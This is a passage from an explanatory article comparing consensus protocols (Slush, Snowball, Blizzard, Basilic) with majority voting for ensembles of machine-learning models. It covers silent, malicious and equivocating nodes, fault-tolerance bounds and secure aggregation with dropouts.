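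In both protocols, a failed poll costs more than it does in Slush, because it wipes out the current run. If each poll succeeds with probability p, the expected number of polls before β successes in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^{\beta}}{(1-p)\,p^{\beta}}$$

With 20 silent nodes among 101, k = 10 and α = 7, p is 0.89. If β is 20, a node needs 84 polls on average. If β is 150, a value that Team Rocket and colleagues use in their examples, it needs about 330 million, even if all the working nodes agree from the start. Replacing silent peers would solve this. But 20 malicious nodes that replied "no" to everyone would cause just as many failed polls in a group that otherwise agreed on "yes", and they would not be replaced, because they reply.

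Amores-Sesar and colleagues proved that this is a general weakness of the counter. A small β gives an attacker a real chance of making a node decide on the minority answer, but the time to a decision grows exponentially with β because every poll carries a fixed risk of resetting the counter. No value of β therefore gives both a negligible risk of failure and a reasonable waiting time, as cryptographers usually define those terms. The theorem applies even if the attacker controls only two nodes and knows nothing about the state of the group.

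The theorem describes what happens as β grows without limit. At realistic values of β, such a small attacker would hardly matter. The proof counts only resets in which the attacker's nodes reach the threshold by themselves. With 101 nodes and ten draws, its lower bound on the probability of such a poll is less than one in 10²⁰ for a single attacking node. The exponential growth becomes a practical problem when a substantial share of nodes are silent or hostile.

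Their proposed replacement, Blizzard, keeps Slush's rule for switching and changes only the rule for deciding. Each node counts all its successful polls for each answer and decides when one total is far enough ahead of the other. A failed poll leaves the lead unchanged instead of resetting it. With the same 20 silent nodes and unanimous replies from the rest, a node would reach a lead of 150 in about 168 polls. Amores-Sesar and colleagues also recommend the lowest possible threshold, six for a sample of ten, because it brings the group to agreement fastest.

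### How many attackers it takes

In *Quantifying Liveness and Safety of Avalanche's Snowball*, Kniep, Laval and colleagues (2024) simulated attackers that try to keep Snowball's honest nodes evenly split. They used software derived from Avalanche's code, with k = 20, α = 15 and β = 20. All messages took the same known time to arrive, and the attackers had no speed advantage. Whenever an honest node polled an attacker, the attacker replied with the answer it believed fewer honest nodes held. They counted an attack as successful if, in more than half of ten runs, no node had decided after 100,000 rounds, which is more than a day at one round per second.

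In a network of 2,000 equal nodes, 5.2% were enough when the attackers used ordinary polls to estimate how many honest nodes held each answer. When they knew the exact numbers, 2.8%, or 56 nodes, were enough. The required share fell as the network grew, consistent with the square-root argument.

Stalling the same network by silence would take about six times as many nodes as the 5.2%. Even if the working nodes never replaced silent peers, about 31% of the network would have to be silent before the remaining nodes, all in agreement, failed to decide by the same criterion.

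Kniep and colleagues also describe an attack on safety that uses equivocation. The attackers keep the network divided, but reply "red" to every query from a chosen set of honest nodes. With 25% of the network, they can keep about 65% of the honest nodes on red. A targeted node then receives red replies about 74% of the time, and each of its polls has a 56% chance of reaching the threshold for red. A single target would need about 246,000 rounds on average to get 20 such polls in a row. With 1,000 targets in a network of 3,000, the first one reaches 20 in a row after about 265 rounds. The attackers then reply "blue" to everyone, and the rest of the network decides on blue. Magureanu and Usher's perfectly malicious nodes cannot do this, because they send everyone the same answer.

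These attacks matter less for payments than they would for an ensemble. In Avalanche, two transactions conflict when both spend the same money, which honest users never try to do. Team Rocket and colleagues therefore accept that conflicting transactions may stall, as long as honest ones go through. But honest models often disagree about a difficult photograph. An attacker could wait for such a photograph and then stall the vote, leaving the group undecided on the inputs for which it most needed one.

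Buchwald and colleagues, most of whom worked at Avalanche's developer, Ava Labs, noted in 2024 that nobody had yet observed a malicious attack on Avalanche's liveness. They designed a fallback anyway. The nodes normally use sampling, but if an attack prevents decisions, they temporarily switch to a conventional protocol that requires votes from a fixed share of all the nodes. The proofs assume that fewer than a fifth of the nodes are Byzantine.

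The fallback also protects against silent nodes. In Buchwald and colleagues' example, a node decides once at least 72 of 80 sampled nodes have supported its answer in 12 polls in a row. If a fifth of the nodes were silent, only about 1.3% of polls would reach 72 even if all the others agreed, so 12 in a row would practically never occur. The conventional protocol needs far more messages in a network of thousands of nodes, so Buchwald and colleagues reserve it for emergencies. An ensemble of 101 models could probably use it from the start.

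## Does dropping faulty nodes make the ensemble more accurate?

Dropping faulty nodes can make the ensemble more accurate if those nodes gave wrong answers before they fell silent. Suppose nine of the eleven models are honest and right 70% of the time. The other two are faulty, and each sends a wrong first answer before its connection breaks. A server that holds all eleven first answers cannot identify the two that came from broken connections, so it counts them all. The right answer wins only if at least six of the nine honest models vote for it, which happens on 73.0% of photographs. In Slush, the two faulty models take no part in the polling. If the other nine poll three models at a time and need two matching replies, they agree on the right answer for 81.4% of photographs.

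This difference, which Magureanu and Usher present as an advantage of consensus learning, reflects both who takes part and how the two procedures decide. If the server left out the two faulty votes and counted the other nine, it would be right on 90.1% of photographs. Dropping the faulty models therefore raises accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and polling instead of counting lowers it by about 9.

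### Polling instead of counting

Magureanu and Usher prove that a majority vote is at least as accurate as Slush when all the models are honest, independent and equally accurate, with an accuracy above one half. Their proof relies on a symmetry in Slush. A group with a given lead for "yes" is as likely to end on "no" as a group with the same lead for "no" is to end on "yes".

With eleven honest models that each have an accuracy of 0.7, exactly seven start with the right answer on 22.0% of photographs, so a majority vote gets those right. Exactly four do on another 1.7%, which a majority vote gets wrong. Slush overturns either lead about 20% of the time, so compared with a majority vote it loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first group and gains only 0.4 on the second. Slush also loses more than it gains for every other pair of opposite leads, because a right lead is always more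 common than a wrong lead of the same size.

Slush's accuracy depends on how many peers each node polls. If a node polls one peer and adopts its answer, the chance that the group ends on "yes" equals the share of nodes that started with "yes", so the group is no more accurate than a single model. At the other extreme, if eleven nodes need six matching replies, a minority of five can never supply them, so Slush always ends on the majority's answer and is as accurate as a majority vote. A threshold of seven would be too high, because no node in a group split six to five could ever change its answer. Magureanu and Usher show that between these extremes Slush is more accurate than a single model, and that its accuracy approaches 1 in very large groups, as a majority vote's does under Condorcet's theorem.

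They also prove that the majority keeps its advantage when some nodes are perfectly malicious, provided the number of such nodes is below the threshold α. The table applies their formulas to eleven models, with samples of three and a threshold of two. Honest models have an accuracy of 0.7 except where the table gives them a wrong first answer.

| The eleven models | Majority of all first answers | Majority of models that still reply | Slush among models that still reply |
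|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven honest | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.828 |
| Ten honest, one perfectly malicious | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.612 |
| Eleven honest, two of which start with a wrong answer | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.642 |
| Nine honest, two perfectly faulty | 0.730 | 0.901 | 0.814 |
| Eight honest, one perfectly malicious, two perfectly faulty | 0.552 | 0.806 | 0.572 |

A single malicious model lowers the accuracy of majority voting by 7 points and that of Slush by 22. The model has one vote under majority voting, but in Slush it repeats its wrong answer to every node that polls it.

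The third and fourth rows start from the same first answers. Slush is less accurate than the majority when the two models with wrong answers stay connected, and more accurate only when they drop out. The gain therefore comes from their absence, not from the discussion among the remaining models.

Experiments with language models have produced a similar result. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a plain majority vote on the first answers. In tests with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, a single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy across seven benchmarks, the vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. Debate did better than the vote on questions about professional medicine, with 81.6% against 79.4%.

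Choi and colleagues explain the average result with a model in which each agent counts its peers' answers as evidence. If the agents are alike, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next, because discussions that correct mistakes are offset by discussions that spread them. Slush has the same property when each node copies one random peer. With larger samples it does better, because it amplifies whichever answer is ahead, but among equally accurate models it still cannot do better than counting the first answers.

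### From faulty votes to a supermajority

Magureanu and Usher compare Slush with a majority that includes faulty votes by treating those votes as a stricter voting rule. A supermajority rule requires δ more votes than a bare majority. With 101 models, a bare majority is 51, so δ = 1 requires 52. Perfectly faulty nodes always vote for the wrong answer, so the right answer needs more votes from the remaining models, just as it would under a supermajority rule.

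They set δ equal to the number of perfectly faulty nodes, but a direct count gives about half that. Suppose 101 models still reply, so the right answer needs 51 votes. If two other nodes have left wrong first answers, there are 103 votes and the right answer needs 52. Two faulty nodes therefore add one required vote, not two. With four faulty nodes, there are 105 votes and the right answer needs 53.

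A single faulty node is a special case because it brings the total to an even number, 102 votes, which makes a 51 to 51 tie possible. If a tie counts as a failure, the right answer needs 52 votes and the paper's figure is correct. If the server breaks ties with a coin toss, the faulty node reduces accuracy by half as much as it would if ties counted as failures.

The equivalence also applies only to how often the group is right. Under a supermajority rule, both answers need the extra vote, so a close result leads to no decision, which normally protects the group from some wrong decisions. Faulty votes instead make it easier for the wrong answer to win. With two of them among 103, the wrong answer needs only 50 votes from the 101 models that still reply.

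The next table shows how much the extra required votes cost when the 101 remaining models are honest and independent.

| Accuracy of each remaining model | No faulty votes (51 needed) | Two faulty votes (52 needed) | Four faulty votes (53 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| 0.60 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| 0.65 | 99.90% | 99.81% | 99.65% |
| 0.70 | 99.999% | 99.997% | 99.993% |

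At a node accuracy of 0.6, two faulty votes lower the majority's accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. If each faulty vote actually raised the number of votes required by one, the loss would be 3.0 points. In the group of eleven, two faulty votes lowered the majority's accuracy by 17 points because they were a much larger share of the total.

### When Slush beats a supermajority

Magureanu and Usher prove that, for honest, independent and equally accurate models, Slush is more accurate than the supermajority rule when the models' accuracy is below a certain threshold. However small δ is, this threshold is above one half. With 51 right answers among 101, a rule that requires 52 always fails, whereas Slush ends on the right answer more than half the time. But Slush sometimes ends on the wrong answer when the right one had enough votes to satisfy the stricter rule. Very close results are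 common when the models are weak and become rare as they improve, so Slush's advantage in such cases matters more for weak models.

Magureanu and Usher calculated how accurate the models can be before Slush may lose its advantage. Their figures for 101 models are lower bounds, so the true limits may be higher.

| Slush settings | One extra required vote | Two extra | Three extra |
|---|---|---|---|
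| k = 10, α = 6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| k = 10, α = 7 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| k = 10, α = 8 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| k = 20, α = 14 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With the last settings, Slush beats a rule that requires one extra vote at accuracies up to at least 0.70, and a rule that requires two extra votes at accuracies up to at least 0.84. By the direct count, these columns describe two and four faulty nodes rather than one and two.

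These limits show which method is more accurate, but not by how much. At a model accuracy of 0.6, Slush with k = 20 and α = 14 must be right on between 96.7% and 97.9% of photographs, because it is more accurate than the majority that needs 52 votes and no more accurate than the one that needs 51. Dropping two faulty nodes therefore gives it an advantage of at most 1.2 percentage points. At 0.7, the two majorities differ by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, so it hardly matters which method is more accurate. Slush can have a useful advantage here only if the models are not much better than a coin toss, or if faulty nodes make up a larger share of the group.

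The higher thresholds in the table make Slush more accurate because a narrow lead is less likely to be overturned. Amores-Sesar and colleagues recommend instead the lowest possible threshold, for fast agreement. Magureanu and Usher point out that consensus protocols and ensembles have different aims. A payment network only has to settle on one of two conflicting transactions, while an ensemble has to settle on the right label.

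Magureanu and Usher conjecture that with enough perfectly faulty nodes and fewer than α malicious ones, Slush will again beat the majority when accuracy is below some limit above one half. They have no proof but offer calculations for k = 20 and α = 14. If ten of the 101 nodes in the polling are malicious, the limit falls only from 0.70 to 0.67 for one extra required vote, and from 0.84 to 0.83 for two.

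Because of the error in converting faulty nodes into required votes, roughly twice as many faulty nodes are needed as the calculations give. This does not refute the conjecture, which requires only that some number of faulty nodes be enough. The conjecture holds narrowly in the small group of eight honest models, one malicious and two faulty, where Slush is right on 57.2% of photographs and the majority on 55.2%. A majority of the nine models that still reply would be right on 80.6%.

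### A counter that pings voters

A server that only collects votes cannot identify a broken connection, as Magureanu and Usher argue. But it could ping each voter and leave out the votes of those that don't reply before a timeout. The faulty nodes in their example receive no responses, so they would fail this test.

Slush has no better way to detect these nodes, since Team Rocket and colleagues also rely on timeouts. A polling node, like a central server, detects a broken connection when a reply doesn't arrive in time.

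Once the server has dropped the silent nodes, it is left with the same group that Slush uses. The two theorems about equally accurate models apply to that group, so a majority vote on its first answers is at least as accurate as Slush, with or without perfectly malicious nodes. With 101 voters, the ping takes at most 202 messages, compared with about 101,000 for 50 rounds of Slush with samples of ten.

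The advantage that Magureanu and Usher attribute to the communication phase thus comes from asking the voters a second time. Slush also reaches a decision without a central server, which is valuable if the participants do not trust anyone to count the votes. A dishonest server operator could exclude voters they disagreed with by claiming that those voters had failed to reply to the ping.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for training models on private data, describes distributed training systems in which each participant hides its contribution behind a random mask. When a participant drops out, the others help the server reconstruct that participant's mask so the server can remove it from the total. A malicious server can mark a working participant as dropped out, reconstruct its mask and read its contribution.

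A central server can also do more against lying nodes than count their votes equally. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that queries separate models for every input. Each model returns a probability for every possible label, but fewer than half of the models may return arbitrary probabilities. Because the server queries each model, it would notice if one returned nothing.

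One simple defence is to replace the ordinary average of these probabilities with one that limits the influence of extreme values. Dhasade and colleagues show that this may not be enough, because when two labels are almost tied, the new average can be very close to the honest models' average and still favour a different label. They trained a neural network to combine the answers, exposed it to simulated attacks during training, and added the new average when the network was in use. With 17 models, four of them corrupted, they measured the network's lowest accuracy across five kinds of attack. Using both the simulated attacks and the new average raised this from 47.4% to 68.0% on a dataset of images in 100 categories, and from 46.0% to 51.4% on a dataset with ten categories.

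### When the dropped nodes were right

Perfectly faulty nodes are wrong by definition, but if connections fail at random, the disconnected models' first answers are as likely to be right as the others'. With eleven models that each have an accuracy of 0.7, dropping two lowers the majority's accuracy from 0.922 to 0.901, and running Slush among the remaining nine lowers it further, to 0.814.

Whether to keep the two votes depends on how accurate they are. They can change the result only when the other nine models split five to four and both votes go to the smaller side. In a five-to-four split, the majority is right 7/3 times as often as it is wrong. Keeping the two votes therefore improves accuracy only if they are both right more than 7/3 times as often as they are both wrong. If they are independent, this requires an accuracy above about 60%.

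So a group should drop these votes only if it has a reason, beyond the broken connection itself, to think that the nodes are also worse at the task. Water inside a bridge sensor, for example, might damage both its radio and its camera.

The case for dropping a faulty node is stronger in systems where every working node returns the correct value. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) describes a training system in which devices, grouped into clusters, report to a server. In one experiment, five clusters of six devices trained a model to recognise people's activities from sensor data. The system was designed to tolerate e wrong reports and s missing ones in a cluster as long as 2e + s was at most 3. Within this limit, accuracy stayed at its normal 92.33%. When 2e + s was 4, 5 and 6, accuracy fell to 90.84%, 72.14% and 40.13%. Here, identifying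 and discarding a wrong report always helps, because the report contains nothing useful. To get the same benefit in an ensemble, the server would have to identify which votes were wrong, and it can't do that from a failed ping.

### Simulations with handwritten letters

The theorems assume that the honest models are equally accurate and make independent errors. Magureanu and Usher also ran simulations without these assumptions. They used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and trained 101 models to tell capital letters from lower-case ones. In the first set of simulations, each model learned from one writer's letters. They tested the models on letters from one, ten and 100 new writers (49, 453 and 4,741 letters). In the smallest test set, one letter changes the measured accuracy by 2 percentage points.

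Many of these models read unfamiliar handwriting poorly. On letters from 100 new writers, a sample of ten stronger models averaged 61%, and half of a weaker sample scored about 52% or less. In a second set of simulations, each model learned from the letters of about 33 writers, and a representative sample of ten averaged about 72% on the same test.

The simulated attackers were perfectly malicious nodes. No nodes dropped out, so the simulations do not test whether dropping faulty nodes improves accuracy. Magureanu and Usher report that Slush generally did better than an equal-weight majority when few nodes were malicious. They acknowledge that a central majority can in principle withstand more malicious nodes, up to half of the group, compared with a third for classical consensus protocols.

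The most robust version of Slush set higher thresholds for more accurate models. With samples of ten, a model that was right 52% of the time needed six matching replies, and one that was right 72% of the time needed eight, which gave the better models more chance to persuade the others. This version resisted attacks better than majority voting when the attackers replaced strong models, and also in the second set of simulations, even with more attackers.

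The comparison was uneven because the thresholds depended on the models' accuracy on the test letters themselves, while the majority vote used no information about accuracy and gave every model one vote. Magureanu and Usher note that only part of the test set should be used for the thresholds, but they used all of it because some of the sets were so small. They did not test log-odds weights, which a server with the same information could have used. Under these weights, the vote of a model with 61% accuracy counts between five and six times as much as that of a model with 52%.

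They also simulated 101 independent models with randomly drawn accuracies. Slush with individual thresholds beat the equal-weight majority by a large margin when the accuracies varied widely. But the simulation set each model's threshold from its exact accuracy, and for independent models with known accuracies, the log-odds majority is the best possible rule. Polling cannot improve on it, because the nodes only pass on their first answers and the random choice of peers adds no information about the input.

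Differences in accuracy can also help Slush when all nodes use the same threshold, but this has been proven only in a narrow case. Magureanu and Usher consider honest models in two groups, a larger one and a smaller, weaker one whose models are right less than half the time. If nine of eleven models have the same accuracy and the other two always start with a wrong answer, Slush beats the majority as long as the nine have an accuracy of at most 0.6. At 0.6, an average of 5.4 of the eleven first answers are right, and the majority is right 48.3% of the time, compared with 48.5% for Slush. Slush does better because it sometimes overturns the majority, which is wrong more often than right.

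Individual thresholds resemble a method that has improved debate among language models. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents state how confident they are in their answers and give more weight to confident peers. If the stated confidence is well calibrated, meaning it matches how often the agent is right, the agents' expected accuracy rises from round to round instead of staying level. Combined with a more varied set of starting answers, this method beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. As with the handwriting models, the gain depended on information about which answers to trust, which an equal-weight vote does not use.

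## What happens to the votes of a node that is later removed?

A group may already hold a node's vote when it removes the node. In Magureanu and Usher's comparison, a central majority keeps the first vote of a disconnected node, while the communication phase continues without the node. A group can instead delete the vote and lower the number of votes it needs to decide.

Suppose a group of eleven models needs eight matching votes, and it removes one model that has already voted "yes". If the group keeps that vote, "yes" needs seven more votes from the other ten models. If it deletes the vote, "yes" needs eight of the ten. If it also lowers the threshold to seven, "yes" needs seven of the ten, as it did when the vote was kept, but "no" also needs only seven instead of eight. Deleting a vote and lowering the threshold by one therefore has the same effect as counting the removed model for both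 answers.

This helps a cheating node less than it seems to. An equivocator can send "yes" to some models and "no" to others, so both sides may already have counted its vote.

### Removing a node that contradicts itself

When Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's Basilic protocol uses proofs of fraud to exclude a node, it deletes the node's votes and lowers the threshold. The protocol allows for three kinds of faulty node. A deceitful node sends conflicting messages but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign node never sends conflicting messages, but it may crash, send outdated messages or hold up the group in some other way. A Byzantine node may do anything, such as sending conflicting messages and then crashing. In hybrid fault models, "benign" instead describes a fault that every receiver can detect on its own.

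Nodes sign their messages and store the ones they receive. If a node can't proceed when its timer runs out, it sends the other nodes all the signed messages it holds for that step to compare with their own. A node that finds two conflicting messages signed by the same node sends them to everyone as proof of fraud. Each receiver checks the signatures, removes the culprit from its list of members, discards the culprit's votes, lowers the threshold by one and counts again.

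Take a committee of four nodes that needs three matching votes. A and B are honest, C is deceitful and D is silent. In one step of Basilic, the nodes confirm to each other what A has proposed:

1. A proposes "yes" to everyone. A and B each send out a signed confirmation of "yes".
2. C sends A a signed confirmation of "yes" and sends B a signed confirmation of "no". D sends nothing.
3. A now has three confirmations of "yes", including its own. It accepts the proposal and sends the three signatures to everyone as a certificate.
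4. B has only two confirmations of "yes", so it cannot proceed. When A's certificate arrives, B finds C's signature on a "yes", which conflicts with the "no" that C sent to B.
5. B sends out the two messages as proof, removes C and lowers its threshold to two. It deletes C's signature from the certificate, which leaves those of A and B. These are now enough, so B also accepts "yes".

When the proof arrives, A also removes C, but it does not have to reconsider the proposal, because the certificate loses one signature and the threshold falls by one. In general, removing nodes never lowers a certificate's signature count by more than it lowers the threshold, so a valid certificate stays valid.

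If B had deleted C's vote without lowering the threshold, B would have needed confirmations from A, B and D, and would have waited for D forever. A classical protocol with four nodes can tolerate only one Byzantine fault. This committee tolerated two faulty nodes because one only equivocated and the other only stayed silent.

### How many faults Basilic tolerates

Let n be the number of nodes, q the number of benign ones, d the number of deceitful ones and h the initial threshold. We assume for now that there are no Byzantine nodes.

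The benign nodes may never reply, so the group can be sure of finishing only if

$$h \le n-q$$

This condition does not include the deceitful nodes. If they hold up the group by equivocating, the group removes them, and each removal lowers both the number of members and the threshold by one.

To split the group, the deceitful nodes must help both answers reach the threshold. Each of them can vote on both sides, which gives 2d votes. The other n − d nodes vote for one answer each, so the two sides have at most n + d votes between them. Both can reach h only if 2h is at most n + d, so agreement requires

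$$2h > n+d$$

Subtracting 2d from both sides gives 2(h − d) > n − d, so the lowered threshold is still more than half of the remaining members even after the group removes every deceitful node.

From the first condition, 2h can be at most 2n − 2q. A suitable threshold therefore exists only if 2n − 2q > n + d, or

$$n > d+2q$$

A Byzantine node can stay silent or equivocate, so it counts in both conditions. With t Byzantine nodes, termination requires h ≤ n − q − t and agreement requires 2h > n + d + t. Together they give

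$$n > 3t+d+2q$$

If all the faults are Byzantine, this is the classical requirement that n exceed 3t. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol can do better on a partially synchronous network, where message delays eventually have a limit but nobody knows when it will take effect. *Hydrozoan* (2026), a consensus protocol for f Byzantine faults and c crashes, needs at least 3f + 2c + 1 nodes, so here too each crash adds two to the number of nodes required.

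The table gives the limits for 100 nodes. The second and third columns apply together, when there are no Byzantine nodes.

| Starting threshold | Benign nodes tolerated | Deceitful nodes tolerated | Byzantine nodes tolerated if there are no other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 19 | 19 |
| 67 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 80 | 20 | 59 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 79 | 10 |

Raising the threshold by one lets the group tolerate two more deceitful nodes but one fewer benign node. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli recommend a low threshold for a closed network such as a data centre, where crashes are the main problem, and a high one for an open network, where participants may profit from a split.

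With a threshold of 67, the group can tolerate 33 deceitful nodes and 33 silent ones at once, which leaves only 34 honest nodes. If it removes all 33 deceitful nodes, 67 members remain and the threshold drops to 34, so the honest nodes can decide without the silent ones. If the threshold stayed at 67, the group would need a vote from every remaining member. Requiring two-thirds of the remaining members would take 45 votes, which is still more than the 34 honest nodes can provide.

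Each Byzantine node counts toward both limits. With 16 Byzantine nodes, the same group can also tolerate 17 benign and 17 deceitful nodes.

Without removal, a deceitful node would be as harmful as a Byzantine one, because it could stall the group as well as split it. The group would then need n > 3(t + d) + 2q. A group of 100 with 33 benign nodes could tolerate at most 11 deceitful ones, even with the best possible threshold.

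### Why silence costs more than equivocation

When a trusted server counts the votes, the right answer wins if n > 2w + s, so tolerating a wrong vote takes twice as many extra nodes as tolerating a missing one. In Basilic, tolerating a silent node takes twice as many extra nodes as tolerating an equivocator. The two results are compatible because they concern different goals and different faults.

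The server keeps the only tally, so a missing vote is missing for everyone. Without a server, two nodes may be missing different votes, so each missing vote the group allows can reduce the number of votes that both nodes count by two.

A group cannot avoid this by also removing silent nodes and lowering the threshold. If slow messages separated two halves of an honest committee, each half would remove the other, and the two could then make conflicting decisions. Proofs of fraud avoid this risk because every node that receives one reaches the same verdict, however late it arrives.

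A wrong vote does harm in the server's tally because the right answer has to win, whereas consensus only requires the honest nodes to agree. A model that sends everyone the same wrong prediction is not deceitful, and it counts as honest in Basilic's bound if it otherwise follows the protocol. All 100 models could therefore predict wrongly without any of them counting toward the faults the group can tolerate.

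Basilic also chooses an answer without considering how many nodes support it. Every node proposes an answer, and the nodes hold a series of binary votes to decide which proposals to accept. The group then adopts the accepted proposal from the node with the lowest number. If the honest nodes all propose "yes" but node 1 is faulty and proposes "no" to everyone, the group may accept node 1's proposal and decide "no". Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's definition of validity rules out this result, but their proof of validity covers only the case in which all nodes are honest.

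The binary votes inside Basilic have a stronger guarantee, because they can only produce an answer that some honest node proposed. An ensemble with two labels could therefore run a single binary vote on its models' predictions to prevent a faulty node from imposing an answer that no honest model gave. The result could still be an answer that only a minority of the honest models gave.

A group needs fewer extra nodes to tolerate silence if it may correct its decisions later. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe a version of Basilic in which honest nodes may disagree for a while. They exchange certificates and settle conflicts by a fixed rule, such as taking the smaller value. Two sets of voters no longer need to have an honest node in common. Each certificate needs only one honest signature, to stop deceitful nodes from producing conflicting certificates forever. The requirement falls to n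 > 2t + d + q, so a silent node adds no more to the required group size than a deceitful one.

### Corrupt nodes that help when they cannot win

*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) tolerates many equivocators without removing them, because it assumes more about what attackers want. It defines an alive-but-corrupt node as one that tries to split the group but helps it decide if it cannot. This assumption comes from payment networks, where an attacker may profit from a split by spending the same money twice, but usually gains nothing from stopping the network and may lose the fees it earns by keeping it running.

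In their system, nodes vote on proposals, and each outside client reads the votes and chooses how many it requires before it treats a proposal as final. Suppose the nodes need 70 votes out of 100 to certify a proposal, and a client requires 80. Any set of 70 nodes shares at least 50 with any set of 80, so the client is safe if at most 49 nodes are faulty. At most 20 of these may be Byzantine, because the client must be able to get 80 votes without them. The other 29 may be alive-but-corrupt.

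A second client can require a different number of votes from the same nodes, perhaps because a larger payment is at stake. A client that notices conflicting votes can also raise its requirement. If a client has assumed too few faults, it may have to reverse a decision it had treated as final.

*Orcaella* (2026) uses the same kind of fault. Its clients can tolerate additional equivocators if they accept two extra message delays. If those equivocators attack, the system may temporarily stop making decisions, but clients that accepted the delays remain safe.

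Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli object that attackers on an open network cannot know in advance whether enough others will join them. In their model, deceitful nodes may keep equivocating even when they cannot succeed, which can stall a group that never removes them. A protocol that tolerates deceitful nodes also tolerates the same number of alive-but-corrupt ones, but the reverse does not hold.

The assumption behind alive-but-corrupt faults would be risky for an ensemble that inspects bridges, because an attacker who wants to hide a crack may be just as satisfied if the group never decides.

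### Removing nodes after the group has split

If more than 33 nodes out of 100 equivocate, they may be able to split a group with a threshold of 67. Each side of the split then holds a certificate with 67 signatures, so at least 34 nodes must have signed both. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) treats such a pair of certificates as proof that all of these nodes broke the protocol, because an honest node signs at most one proposal for each position in the record.

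The group can use this evidence to remove the culprits, but some honest nodes have already acted on a decision that will be overturned. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) describes a payment system that excludes the proven equivocators and uses their deposits to cover the losses from the disagreement. An ensemble could likewise compensate people for the cost of a wrong inspection, but it could not reverse a decision to keep a bridge open.

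The recovery procedure in *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) counts a vote only if its signer is still an active member, and it calculates majorities from the reduced membership. With 100 nodes and 34 proven culprits, 66 members remain and a majority is 34. Subtracting one from Basilic's threshold for each culprit would give 33, which is only half of the remaining members. This happens because 34 culprits are one more than that threshold can tolerate.

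Deletion can also change a result that the group has already calculated. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) applies deletion to nodes that train a shared model. Each node signs its update to the model, passes it on, and keeps a copy of every update it receives. The nodes then combine the updates by averaging those closest to their neighbouring updates. If a node signs two different updates for the same round, the two signatures are permanent proof against it.

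If a proof arrives after some nodes have calculated the average, they leave out the convicted node's update and recalculate. Honest nodes may hold different results until the proof has reached every node, but afterwards they all hold exactly the same one. Gillespie tested this with ten simulated nodes, three of them Byzantine. In one test, a node received the proof only after it had combined the updates, and its new result matched the other nodes' results.

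A node that sends everyone the same harmful update leaves no such proof. Gillespie relies on the averaging rule to limit the damage and guarantees only that the nodes obtain the same result, not that it is accurate.

### Answers from nodes that have crashed

A protocol that tolerates only crashes has no reason to delete a crashed node's earlier messages, since they are as trustworthy as any others. Deleting them may also be dangerous, because another node may already have acted on them.

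In Chandra and Toueg's protocol, for example, the coordinator of the first round may propose its own prediction. Suppose it proposes "yes", and six of the eleven models, including itself, adopt that answer. The coordinator receives the six acceptances, announces the decision to one other model and then crashes. That model has decided "yes", although the others may not have received the decision.

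Because six models have adopted "yes", the protocol's round-number rule requires every later coordinator to propose it again. If the group deleted that answer because the model that gave it had crashed, the remaining models could decide "no" and contradict the model that had already decided "yes". The final decision may therefore be a crashed model's prediction, even if most of the surviving models originally predicted "no".

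The same principle applies in Malkhi and colleagues' protocol. When a leader falls silent, its replacement must build on the highest-ranking certified proposal that the other nodes report, so a proposal that has collected enough votes can be kept after the leader that made it is replaced.

Basilic keeps proposals too. Once one honest node has accepted a proposal, the proposal's certificate will eventually lead all the other honest nodes to accept it, even if the proposer has been removed. The published algorithm also has no step for withdrawing an accepted proposal if the group later convicts the proposer of fraud, so Basilic may still decide on a convicted node's proposal, even though it deletes that node's confirmations of other proposals.

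### Updates from phones that disconnect

Secure aggregation handles dropouts in a similar way, although its main purpose is privacy. It is used in federated learning, where phones train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation prevents it from reading any single one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version designed for phones that may disconnect at any time.

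Each pair of phones agrees on a random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so these pairwise masks cancel in the sum. Each phone also adds a private mask. In the following example, the updates are single numbers and all sums keep only their last two digits.

| Phone | Update | Pairwise masks | Private mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20, +30 | 11 | 66 |
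| B | 7 | −20, +40 | 22 | 49 |
| C | 9 | −30, −40 | 33 | 72 |

The three numbers sent add up to 187, which becomes 87 when the first digit is dropped. The server subtracts the private masks, which total 66, and gets 21, the sum of the three updates.

Before the phones send these numbers, they split the secrets behind their masks into shares and distribute them to each other. Any two of the three shares are enough to recover a secret here, but one share alone reveals nothing. What the server asks for depends on when a phone disconnects:

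- If C disconnects after sending 72, A and B provide their shares of C's private mask. The server can still remove all three private masks, so the total is 21 and includes C's update.
- If C disconnects before sending anything, the server has only 66 and 49. A and B provide their shares of the secret behind C's pairwise masks, and the server removes the 30 and 40 that no longer cancel. The total is 12, the sum of A's and B's updates.

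A phone's update counts if it arrives before the deadline, even if the phone drops out before the server calculates the sum. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) illustrates the same rule with four users. User 2 drops out in the first round and user 3 in the second, so the total includes users 1, 3 and 4, although only users 1 and 4 remain at the end. The protocol in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) also keeps a client's masked model if the client drops out after uploading it.

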